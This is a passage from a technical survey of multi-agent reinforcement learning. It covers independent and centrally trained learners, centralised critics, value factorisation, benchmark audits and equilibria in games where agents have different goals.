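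It still needs some coordination, because if both agents choose the fast rate, the original problem returns. It also doesn't help the agents choose among equilibria. If both already play B in the climbing game, neither gains by changing its action alone, whatever its learning rate.

### Modelling partners from one's own data

An agent that cannot see its partners' actions may be able to infer something about them from their effects. Dynamics-Aware Context (DAC), the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, works as follows:

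1. Each agent keeps a sliding window of its most recent states, actions and rewards.
2. A neural network assigns the window to one of a small number of contexts, c. A second network uses the context to predict the next state and reward, which trains both networks to make the contexts informative.
3. The agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, c) for each action in each context.
4. It rates each action by its value in the most favourable context, φᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, c), with the maximum taken over c.

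The contexts target non-stationarity, and the maximum targets relative overgeneralisation. The ratings are unreliable early in training, so the agents choose actions using a separate value function, which gradually learns to match the ratings.

Li and colleagues first tried a one-step game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The team receives 8 if both agents choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second or both choose the third, −12 if only one chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary independent learners ended up earning 6, while DAC and hysteretic learners both earned 8. DAC rated the three actions 8.03, 5.96 and 5.95, close to the best reward each could earn.

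In this game, the context seems to have grouped together the plays that turned out well. Li and colleagues take the contexts to represent the partners' policies, but the values of all three actions came from the same context, and no single partner policy could make all three values that high.

In a harder test, two predators received a reward of 1 if they captured a prey together and a penalty of P if one tried alone. Ordinary learners succeeded only with P = 0. Hysteretic learners also succeeded with P = 0.3 and 0.5, though their performance declined later in training, and only DAC succeeded with P = 1. On four combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, DAC beat ordinary independent learners on three and matched them on the fourth, while hysteretic learners did badly on all four. Each result comes from five runs. DAC needs experience of a wide range of situations, and comparing contexts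 takes more computation as their number grows.

In *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Niedziółka-Domański, 2026), each agent learns a model of what follows its own actions, treating its partners' behaviour as part of the environment. For every available action, the model predicts a reward r̂ and a next state ŝ. The agent usually takes the action with the highest r̂ + γV(ŝ), where V is its learned estimate of how good a state is. If a partner changes, the agent's choices shift only as its model and value estimates adjust, which is meant to make its policy more stable for the other agents.

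The test was a navigation task where agents spread out to cover landmarks and lose points for collisions. Every agent saw all the positions. With three agents and 200,000 episodes, independent deep Q-learners showed no improvement, while the model-based agents overtook MADDPG, which trains agents together using a centralised critic. With four and eight agents, the model-based method and MADDPG did about equally well.

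It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the model, because the methods also differ in the experience they learn from. The deep Q-learners trained their value estimates on old experience from a replay buffer, while the new method updates V only from fresh experience. Using fresh experience alone removes one way changing partners mislead a learner.

### Detecting when something has changed

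An agent that knew when its partners had changed could discard old experience at the right moment. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a detector that watches only the return from each episode. It averages the last eight returns and then tracks how sharply this average moves:

Vₑ = β(R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vₑ₋₁

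where R̄ₑ is the moving average after episode e and β, here a smoothing weight, is 2/3. A statistical test compares the ten latest values of V with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the two samples hardly overlap.

The experiment used two agents. A speaker saw the colour of the target landmark and sent a message, and a listener saw the landmarks and moved. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule for which landmark earned the reward. They ran each case three times and compared the full detector with one that tested the moving average directly:

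| Change | Detector | Episodes until first alarm | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rule | Full | 251 | 10.7 |
| Reward rule | Moving average only | 104 | 298.3 |
| Colours | Full | 262 | 8.3 |
| Colours | Moving average only | 52 | 300.3 |

The simpler detector's speed is little evidence that it responded to the change, because it raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes and would soon have raised one anyway. The full detector raised a false alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes, so its delay of about 250 episodes suggests that it did respond to the change. A third version, which tested the raw returns, detected each change in only one run out of three, after thousands of episodes.

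However, the full detector was sensitive to its settings. Averaging ten returns instead of eight raised the delay in detecting the colour change from 262 episodes to 1,100. The experiment tested sudden changes in the task, not in a partner's policy, and trained the agents together with MADDPG. A partner that is still learning changes a little in almost every episode, so there may be no clear point to detect.

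### Potential games

Some of the strongest guarantees for separate learners concern potential games. In these games, a single function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential, tracks every agent's incentives. If agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others' policies π₋ᵢ stay fixed, then

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where Vᵢ is agent i's own expected return. If all agents have the same reward, the team's value serves as Φ. The rewards can also differ. Suppose agent 1 in the climbing game received a bonus of 100 whenever agent 2 played C. Agent 1 cannot affect that bonus by changing its own action, so the original payoff table is still a potential for both agents.

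*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies potential games with several states, all visible to every agent. The definition implies that agent i's value Vᵢ is the potential Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. That term drops out when agent i takes the gradient of Vᵢ with respect to its own policy, which leaves the gradient of Φ. If all agents take a gradient step at the same time, their steps therefore add up to one step of gradient ascent on Φ, as if a single learner had taken it, although no agent needs to know Φ or see the others' actions.

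A joint policy is an ε-approximate equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents reach one after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² if they know their exact gradients, and to 1/ε⁶ if they estimate the gradients from experience. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 steps and a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors.

Later work improved both figures. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduced the sample requirement to 1/ε⁵ and removed the explicit dependence on the number of states from the 1/ε² bound. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reached 1/ε, the same order as for a single agent, with exact evaluation and some extra assumptions.

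It can be hard to tell whether a game belongs to this class. Leonardos and colleagues give examples in which every state on its own is a potential game but the game as a whole is outside the class, because the agents' actions also determine which state comes next.

None of these results guarantees the best equilibrium. In the climbing game, (B, B) fully satisfies the theorem, although it gives a reward of 7 instead of 11. Even (C, C), which gives a reward of 5, is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1, because no agent can gain more than 1 by changing only its own action.

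### Where independent learning is provably hard

Without a potential function, even much weaker goals can be impossible to achieve. A common one is no regret, which means that an agent's average regret per episode shrinks to zero. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent earned and the reward the best fixed policy would have earned it in hindsight.

Efficient no-regret algorithms exist for games with a single state. If every agent runs one, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

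Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, show that this does not extend to games with many states, even if every agent sees the state. They prove two kinds of result:

- If the game is known, no polynomial-time algorithm gives every agent low regret in all games with three players. The same is true with two players if their policies react only to the current state. Both results assume that certain problems, including finding an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, have no polynomial-time algorithm.
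- If the game is unknown, the agents need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players. This holds without any such assumption.

The proof relies on separate learners choosing their actions independently in each episode. A no-regret run would therefore give a coarse correlated equilibrium made up of a fairly short list of independent joint policies. Foster and colleagues turn any ordinary two-player game into a Markov game in which such a list reveals an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Finding that approximate equilibrium is believed to be hard.

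The same argument applies if one central algorithm picks all the policies, as long as the agents' actions remain independent. A shared source of randomness would help. In V-learning, for example, agents learn separately and then use common random bits to draw a joint policy from a coarse correlated equilibrium.

These results concern games in which agents may have different rewards. If the agents share a reward and the state is visible, the hard cases do not arise for a central algorithm, because it can compute the best joint policy and play it in every episode, which leaves no agent with regret.

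### When the state is hidden

Hidden states make planning hard even for one agent, but some conditions make it easier. One is observability, which requires that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. A single agent can then estimate the current state from its recent history alone, and planning and learning take quasi-polynomial time.

Observability alone is not enough when there are several agents, because their private observations can lead them to conflicting beliefs, as in the tiger problem. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) gives complexity results that justify requiring both observability and shared information. Under these two assumptions, it presents a quasi-polynomial learning algorithm, although Jordan and Kamgarpour note that the algorithm's complexity grows exponentially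 with the number of agents.

In May 2026, Jordan and Kamgarpour proved that agents can do without sharing in a restricted class of partially observable potential games. Their main assumption is that the dynamics are decoupled. Each agent has its own part of the state, which only its own actions affect, and its observations depend only on that part:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × Pₙ(sₙ′ | sₙ, aₙ)

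P(o | s) = P₁(o₁ | s₁) × … × Pₙ(oₙ | sₙ)

The starting states are independent too, but each agent's reward may depend on everyone's states and actions. For example, when households trade electricity, each household's battery level depends on its own use and charging, but the price depends on what all of them buy and sell.

Decoupling prevents conflicting beliefs because one agent's observations contain no information about another agent's part of the state. The joint belief is the product of the private beliefs. The tiger problem is not decoupled, since both agents listen to the same tiger and either can move it by opening a door.

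The proof also requires that old information fades. Updating two different beliefs on the same action and observation must shrink the distance between them to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value. Each agent can then use only its last m observations and the actions between them. With h steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a joint policy's value is at most 4h²(1 − ρ)^(m − 1). For h = 20 and ρ = 0.5, using the last 15 observations keeps the error below 0.1.

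Each agent then repeats the following procedure:

1. It plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, sometimes trying random actions, while the others do the same.
2. From its own data, it estimates how its windows follow one another and what reward each action brings on average.
3. It works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each window.
4. It shifts its policy a small way towards those actions. If everyone jumped to a best response at once, the joint policy could go round in circles.

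With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the joint policies along the way is an ε-approximate equilibrium, even against deviations that use the full history. The computation and the number of samples are at most of the order of

(κn h|A||Ω| ÷ qε)^(c log(|A| ÷ qε) ÷ ρ) × log(1/δ)

Here |A| and |Ω| are the largest numbers of actions and observations any agent has, q is a lower bound on the probability of each observation in each state, and c is a constant. The factor κ measures how much more often a best response would reach some window than the agent's actual policy does. The number of agents n appears only in the base, so the bound does not grow exponentially with n. The accuracy ε appears in both the base and the exponent, which makes the bound quasi-polynomial as long as κ is not too large.

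Jordan and Kamgarpour write that, to their knowledge, this is the first proof of its kind for independent learning in partially observable games. The method is still far from practical, though. With two actions and two possible observations, a window of 15 observations can take about 537 million forms. The theorem does not identify which of the joint policies reached during learning is the good one, and nobody yet knows which natural problems have a small κ. All the agents must also agree beforehand to run the same algorithm.

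### What it takes to leave a poor equilibrium

The tiger problem has some very poor equilibria. If both agents open the left door at each of three steps, their expected total reward is −45, compared with 5.19 for the best joint policy. Neither agent can raise the reward by changing its actions alone, because listening while the other opens a door lowers the expected reward for that step from −15 to −46.

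Mandersloot tested what would get learners out of such traps. Two deep Q-learners trained on the three-step problem for a million episodes, with 50 runs for each design and either a small or a large neural network. The table shows how many runs ended at the best joint policy:

| What the learners used | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Own history only | 44 | 22 |
| Own history and the occupancy state | 20 | 22 |
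| The same, but exploring with whole prescriptions | 26 | 23 |
| The same, but with both agents exploring at the same moments | 0 | 2 |
| The second agent also sees the first one's current prescription | 46 | 46 |
| The same, but starting in a poor equilibrium | 45 | 43 |

Plain independent learners with small networks did well overall, but if the agents in a run settled into opening a door together at the wrong time, they kept doing it. Knowing the occupancy state did not help, because it describes what the agents have done so far, not what the other agent will try next.

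Exploring at the same moments made things worse, because an agent could then learn about a new action only while its partner was acting at random. In the last step, even an agent that knows where the treasure is averages −23.7 for opening the correct door while its partner acts at random.

The successful design put the agents in sequence during training. Suppose both are stuck opening the left door in the first step. If agent 1 tries listening, agent 2 sees this prescription before it chooses its own. Agent 2 may respond badly at first, but over many trials it learns to listen whenever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then gets more reward from listening than from opening the door, so it switches permanently and agent 2 follows. For the runs in the last row of the table, Mandersloot temporarily changed the rewards to force the agents into one of five poor policies, and in most runs the agents still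 escaped.

For this, the agents had to know the transition and observation functions, read each other's networks during training, and know in advance at which steps each would explore. After training, each agent could act on its private history alone. A developer who trains both agents in one simulator can meet these requirements, but two companies that keep their robots' software secret cannot. Tracking the occupancy state was also slow. With four steps, a thousand training episodes took 4,686 seconds, compared with 29 for plain independent learners.

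## Training together and acting apart

A developer who owns all the agents can train them together, using centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). This partly restores the single controller, because one program may use every agent's observations and actions during training, and often the hidden state. Once trained, each agent still acts on its own private history.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces CTDE to Dec-POMDP planning and team theory. CTDE has no formal definition, but Amato applies the term to any method whose agents learn with information they would lack during execution, including one another's network weights. By that standard, some experiments with supposedly independent learners also use CTDE, because all the agents share one policy network that tells them apart only by a number in its input.

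### A critic that sees everything

Actor-critic methods split the learner in two. The actor is the policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Agent i's policy then moves in the direction

Q × ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

which is the policy-gradient step with the critic's estimate Q in place of the return G. An agent that learns alone has a critic Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ). A centralised critic Q(h, a) takes in every agent's history and action. Only training uses the critic, so the developer can discard it afterwards.

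Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is a widely used method of this kind. Its critic estimates the advantage Â of each step, roughly r + γV(h′) − V(h), which is how much better the step turned out than the critic expected. Let w be the probability of the chosen action under agent i's new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Agent i adjusts its policy to maximise the average of

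min(wÂ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

where clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6. This prevents sudden jumps in the policy. Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same formula, but each agent computes Â with its own critic, from its own history.

A centralised critic looks like a cure for the troubles of the climbing game, since it can learn that (A, A) pays 11. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this knowledge does not help the policies. If both critics are accurate, they are related by

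Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ]

so on average they push agent i's policy in exactly the same direction. When agent 1 tries A against a random partner, the centralised critic returns 11, −30 or 0, depending on what the partner did. The average is −6.33, as it is for an agent learning alone, and C still looks best. In experiments with 50 runs per method, actors with either kind of critic settled on (C, C), while a single controller always found (A, A).

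*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) tested nine learning algorithms on a repeated version of the game. The two algorithms that choose both actions jointly reached 11 every time, but MAPPO and IPPO did not. DCMAC comes very close to a single controller, because one network sees all the information and sets every agent's action probabilities. But it draws each action separately, so it cannot make (A, A) likely without also making (A, B) and (B, A) likely along the way, and it always ended at 7.

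Centralised critics also make policy updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a breakfast game in which one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other pairs earn nothing. If the second agent picks at random, the first agent's own critic values cereal at 1.5 every time, while a centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The average is the same, but the policy's training signal varies more. However, the centralised critic is easier to train, because it receives the drink as an input and doesn't have to average over the possibilities. Which effect matters more depends on the task.

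### When the critic knows the state

Many CTDE methods give the critic the hidden state instead of the agents' histories, because the state is shorter and the simulator already provides it. This can teach the agents the wrong behavior. Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups with equal probability. An agent can guess, earning 10 if right and losing 10 if wrong, or it can look, losing 1. After every guess, the environment hides the coin again. Guessing blindly earns 0 on average, while looking and then guessing earns 9 every two steps.

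A critic that takes only the state as input does not account for the information the agent gains by looking. Looking doesn't move the coin, so the critic predicts the same future reward V before and after the look. If the agent treats the two cups alike, V is also the same for both positions of the coin. The critic therefore values looking at −1 + γV and a blind guess at 0 + γV, which trains the agent to guess without looking. A critic that takes the history as input predicts more reward after a look than before one, because an agent that has looked will guess correctly.

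In general, as Lyu and colleagues show, a state-based critic gives the right gradient only if

Q(h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h) Q(s, a)

A critic based only on the state, Q(s, a), is often biased because it averages over all the histories that can lead to state s, including those of agents that know much more or much less. The error can be arbitrarily large. Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that uses both history and state, Q(h, s, a), which removes the bias but makes updates even noisier. On most of the benchmarks they tried, the choice of critic made no significant difference, which they connect to how little information is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks.

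### Splitting the team's value

Value factorisation takes a different route. The agents together learn the value Q(h, a) of joint actions, but build it from individual values Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) that each agent can use alone. For this to work, each agent's own best action has to make up the best joint action:

argmax Q(h, a) = ⟨argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)⟩

Researchers call this the individual-global-max (IGM) condition. Value decomposition networks (VDN) meet it by adding the individual values together. QMIX allows any function f that never falls when an individual value rises:

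Q(h, a) ≈ f(Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

A mixing network with non-negative weights computes f, and the weights may depend on the hidden state. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and r + γQ(h′, a′), where a′ is the joint action in which each agent i takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. Finding a′ takes one short search per agent instead of a search through all joint actions. After training, the developer discards the mixing network and each agent keeps its own Qᵢ.

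The limits of this approach are easy to see in a small repair game from Bhustali and colleagues. Two machines have both failed, and each has an agent that can repair it or do nothing. The plant runs if at least one machine works. Suppose that a repair costs 1 and a stopped plant costs 10. The table gives the true payoffs and the closest fit each method can achieve if all four joint actions count equally:

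| Agent 1, agent 2 | True payoff | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotonic fit (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing | −10 | −7.5 | −10 |
| Nothing, repair | −1 | −3.5 | −1.33 |
| Repair, nothing | −1 | −3.5 | −1.33 |
| Repair, repair | −2 | +0.5 | −1.33 |

Agent 1 should repair if agent 2 does nothing, and do nothing if agent 2 repairs. A monotonic function cannot represent this, because it requires agent 1 to rank its actions in the same order whatever agent 2 does. With either fit, both agents rank repair above doing nothing, so both repair and the team incurs a penalty of 2 instead of 1. If the plant needed both machines, it would be correct for both agents to repair.

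Bhustali and colleagues conclude that neither method can represent the best joint action in this game, which is slightly too strong for QMIX. QMIX can rank "repair, nothing" highest, but only by rating "nothing, repair" no higher than "nothing, nothing", a large error that ordinary training avoids. A later variant, weighted QMIX, makes such errors count less by giving promising joint actions more weight in training, and Amato notes that some choice of weights always recovers the optimal policy. Another method, QPLEX, can represent any individual values that satisfy the IGM condition.

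But private observations can make the condition impossible to satisfy. In the two-step tiger problem, a single controller has both agents open a door if they heard the growl on the same side and listen if they didn't. So when agent 1 hears a growl from the left, its best action is to open the right-hand door if agent 2 also heard the left, and to listen if agent 2 heard the right. Q₁ depends only on what agent 1 heard, so its highest-valued action is the same in both cases, however flexible the mixing network is.

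### Copying a controller that sees everything

A developer can also train a centralised controller first and then teach separate agents to imitate it. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams whose members cannot communicate and can watch only one other actor at a time. The agents first learned policies that assume a view of the whole team. Each agent then learned to estimate the team's state by watching one outsider, such as the prey in a hunt, whose movements react to the whole team.

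| Task | Policies with full view | Estimates from a common outsider | Estimates from watching different actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 100.0% | 92.0% | 13.3% |
| Football | 67.3% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Drone convoy | 99.1% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| Firefighting | 98.6% | 71.0% | 49.3% |
| Market | 97.5% | 97.5% | 38.3% |

The figures are success rates over 1,000 episodes. Watching the same outsider kept the agents' estimates close, much as a shared microphone would help the two agents in the tiger problem. The two estimation methods differ in other ways, so shared observation may not explain the whole gap. The outsider also followed a fixed policy, and an outsider that learned to mislead the team might undo the benefit.

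### IPPO against MAPPO

If the two kinds of critic push policies in the same direction on average, a centralised critic should help mainly when it is easier to learn accurately. In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues asked whether independent learning might be enough for a standard set of StarCraft battles. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) cite that work in *TABX* for the finding that centralised critics can generalise poorly or give misleading estimates, and that independent learning can then do better.

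Results from Lee and colleagues' own battle simulator suggest when this happens. They trained IPPO and the centralised-critic method in eight scenarios, with five runs each, and IPPO did better in three. In two of those three, an agent can judge how a battle is going from what it sees itself, so the global state mostly adds irrelevant detail to the critic's input. In two other scenarios, the enemies start out of sight, and the centralised critic's estimates were much more accurate than IPPO's. Smaller errors went with higher returns (the correlation between error and return was −0.82).

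Other recent results mostly favour MAPPO. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared MAPPO with IPPO in 32 scenarios, and MAPPO had the higher median return in 29. Some of its leads were tiny, however, and IPPO was ahead in the card game Hanabi. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned a board game faster than independent learners and earned more. *EU-ETS under attack* (2026), which models power companies under the European carbon market, notes that IPPO has a practical advantage because no agent's network has to grow when more agents join. But IPPO does not guarantee that an agent can tell how much its own action contributed to a result.

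### Do the benchmarks need any of this?

Good scores on these benchmarks are the main evidence that learning methods can handle Dec-POMDPs. Tessera and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks make agents reason from private histories. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 scenarios from seven suites, with ten random seeds each and settings tuned for each scenario. In five Overcooked kitchens where every agent sees everything, they used only IPPO. With each algorithm, they trained one set of agents that had memory, through recurrent networks, and one set that reacted only to the latest observation. Agents did not share network weights.

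The memory test compared the returns, J, of agents with and without memory, pairing runs by seed and algorithm. A scenario passed if the differences, J(with memory) − J(without memory), were significantly above zero (one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p < 0.05) and the agents' histories also influenced their actions.

For influence of this sort, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

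I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

If two agents each go left or right with equal probability and always match, one agent's action carries 1 bit of information about the other's. If they choose independently, it carries none. A conditional version leaves out whatever a further variable already explains. The audit used four such measures:

| What it tests | Information between | Given |
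|---|---|---|
| Use of history | An agent's history and its action | Its current observation |
| Private information | Agent i's history and agent j's action | Agent j's history |
| Synchronous coordination | The two agents' current actions | Their current observations |
| Temporal coordination | Agent i's past and agent j's current action, averaged over the episode | Agent j's past |

Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be above zero by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode, which breaks any real connection, and counted a measure only if it exceeded its average on the shuffled data. They took the highest value for any agent under any training method, so a scenario failed only if no agent showed the behaviour under any method.

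| Suite | Memory helps | Private information matters | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving to landmarks) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (StarCraft-like battles) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robots with divided control) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
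| Overcooked V1 (shared kitchens) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

The agents' histories influenced their actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory reliably helped in only 16. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met every criterion. Its largest gain from memory came in a speaker-and-listener task, where the listener learns about the goal only through a narrow message channel.

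The measures seem to pick up real features of the tasks. Overcooked V2 was designed to hide information from teammates, and private information mattered in 9 of its 11 kitchens, compared with 1 of 5 in V1. The maps behind SMAX V2 were also designed to make hidden information matter more, but it mattered in two-thirds of the maps in both versions.

A high score in most of these scenarios is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can handle what makes Dec-POMDPs hard. An algorithm could get the best scores on Overcooked without inferring anything from past observations. Even a very small benchmark can be more demanding, such as the tiger problem, where agents without memory do badly.

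The audit has limits too. Tessera and colleagues stress that their probes measure what agents learned to do under IPPO and MAPPO, not what a task requires, so a better algorithm might make more use of memory. They attribute the Hanabi result to the two methods' failure to exploit recurrent networks. The same failure may explain the Overcooked V2 result, where agents with memory had a lower median return than those without it in nine of the eleven kitchens. Memory cannot make the best possible policy worse, so the agents with memory were probably harder to train. The information measures also have a low threshold. With no real connection, an estimate would still exceed the shuffled average about half the time, so a failure on these measures is more informative than a pass.

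### What separate control costs in engineering

Benchmark scores rarely show how far agents fall short of a single controller's best possible performance, because nobody can compute that optimum for large problems. Bhustali and colleagues chose systems small enough for the optimum to be computed. Four components wear out at different rates, and each has its own agent, which can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. Inspections identify damage correctly 80% to 90% of the time. Repairs cost 30 to 90, inspections cost 3 to 8, and any intervention adds a fee of 4. Each step also carries a penalty of 750 times the probability of a breakdown.

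The system works as long as k of the four components work. With k = 4, every component is essential. With k = 1, any one of them is enough, so the system has a great deal of redundancy. A near-optimal planner for POMDPs supplied the single controller's cost C*, and the price of decentralisation is the extra cost as a share of it:

(C − C*) ÷ C* × 100%

These are the gaps for the best of ten training runs, worked out from the reported costs:

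| Method | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single controller that learns (DDQN) | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| All information, separate choices (DCMAC) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| MAPPO | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| IPPO | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| **Average of all seven decentralised methods** | **0.3%** | **2.2%** | **5.6%** | **10.3%** |

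The loss from acting separately grows with redundancy, as the repair game suggests. If every component is essential, an agent should look after its own whatever the others do, but if one is enough, the value of a repair depends on what the others are doing. With k = 1, the near-optimal controller maintained the two components that were cheapest to repair and let the others fail. The best decentralised method, another actor-critic learner with a centralised critic, came within 6.3% of that controller. Its agents maintained the same two components and repaired each one every five steps, at staggered times, although neither agent could observe the time.

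Decentralisation explains only part of the gap. With k = 3, the learned single controller did slightly worse than the average decentralised method, so ordinary learning errors could account for the whole 2.2%. With k = 1, the single controller was within 1% of the optimum, so separate control clearly matters in that case. Private information cannot be the whole explanation, because DCMAC's agents could see the estimated condition of every component while acting and still lost 6.8%.

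The percentages also make the trend look somewhat stronger than it is, because redundant systems cost much less to run. The average extra cost was 2.0 with k = 4, 6.6 with k = 3, 7.8 with k = 2 and 5.2 with k = 1. The relative gap also grew with redundancy in smaller systems and under other cost settings. The size of the gap in larger systems is unknown.

### What training together requires

CTDE needs records that cover the whole team. QMIX, for example, learns from records that each contain every agent's history and action, the common reward and usually the state, all from the same step. A simulator produces these automatically. Without one, the agents' owners would have to pool their logs and match them by time step. Pooled logs would still not be enough for MAPPO, which needs fresh experience from the current policies after every update, so the agents would have to keep acting together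 while they learned.

VDN and QMIX also need a common reward, because they split a single team value into a value for each agent. Centralised critics can handle separate rewards, and the critic in *EU-ETS under attack* has one output for each agent's reward. But that works because one research team wrote down every company's reward and trained every company's policy.

Real companies seldom have such a trainer. If two delivery firms' robots use the same pavements, joint training would require each firm to give its rival, or a third party both trust, a record of where its robots went and what they saw. The firms would also have to say what they want their robots to achieve and let the trainer change both policies at once. Whenever either firm updated its software, they would have to repeat the process, since each robot would have learned to work with the other's old policy. Where centralised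 training is cumbersome or impossible, Lyu and colleagues recommend that each agent learn with its own critic.

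## When the agents have different goals

Each of two rival delivery firms wants its own parcels to arrive first, so no single reward function describes what both firms' robots are for. The partially observable stochastic game (POSG) allows for this by giving each agent its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a). A joint policy π then has one value for each agent instead of one for the team:

Vᵢ(π) = E[ Rᵢ(s⁰, a⁰) + γRᵢ(s¹, a¹) + γ²Rᵢ(s², a²) + … ]

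A change that raises one agent's value may lower another's, so there is in general no best joint policy.

### From optimum to equilibrium

Suppose two drivers reach a junction at the same moment. Each would like to go first, and both want to avoid a crash. The first number in each cell is driver 1's reward and the second is driver 2's:

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
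| **Driver 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

When there is no single number to maximise, game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. The junction has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, and each driver prefers the one in which it goes. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 3/14. The other then earns 0.21 on average whether it goes or waits, so neither has a reason to change. Both drivers earn less than in either of the other equilibria, and they crash about 5% of the time.

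Agents with a common reward may also have to choose between equally good joint actions, but any tie-breaking rule suits all of them, whereas the drivers prefer different rules.

Repeated play adds many more equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these rewards:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
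|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Games with this conflict between individual and joint interests are called social dilemmas.

If the game has no fixed end, a player can use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. With γ = 0.96, always cooperating against tit-for-tat earns a discounted average of −1 per round. Always defecting earns 0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × (−2) = −1.92, and alternating between defecting and cooperating earns −1.47. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium at −1 each, but two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at −2 each.

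Most partially observable stochastic games (POSGs) of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, and these can be arbitrarily bad (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*). An equilibrium also gives an agent no guidance if the agent believes the others may not follow it (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*).

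### Restoring a single controller with a weighted sum

A planner could try to recover a single objective by choosing a weight wᵢ for each agent and maximising

W(π) = w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π)

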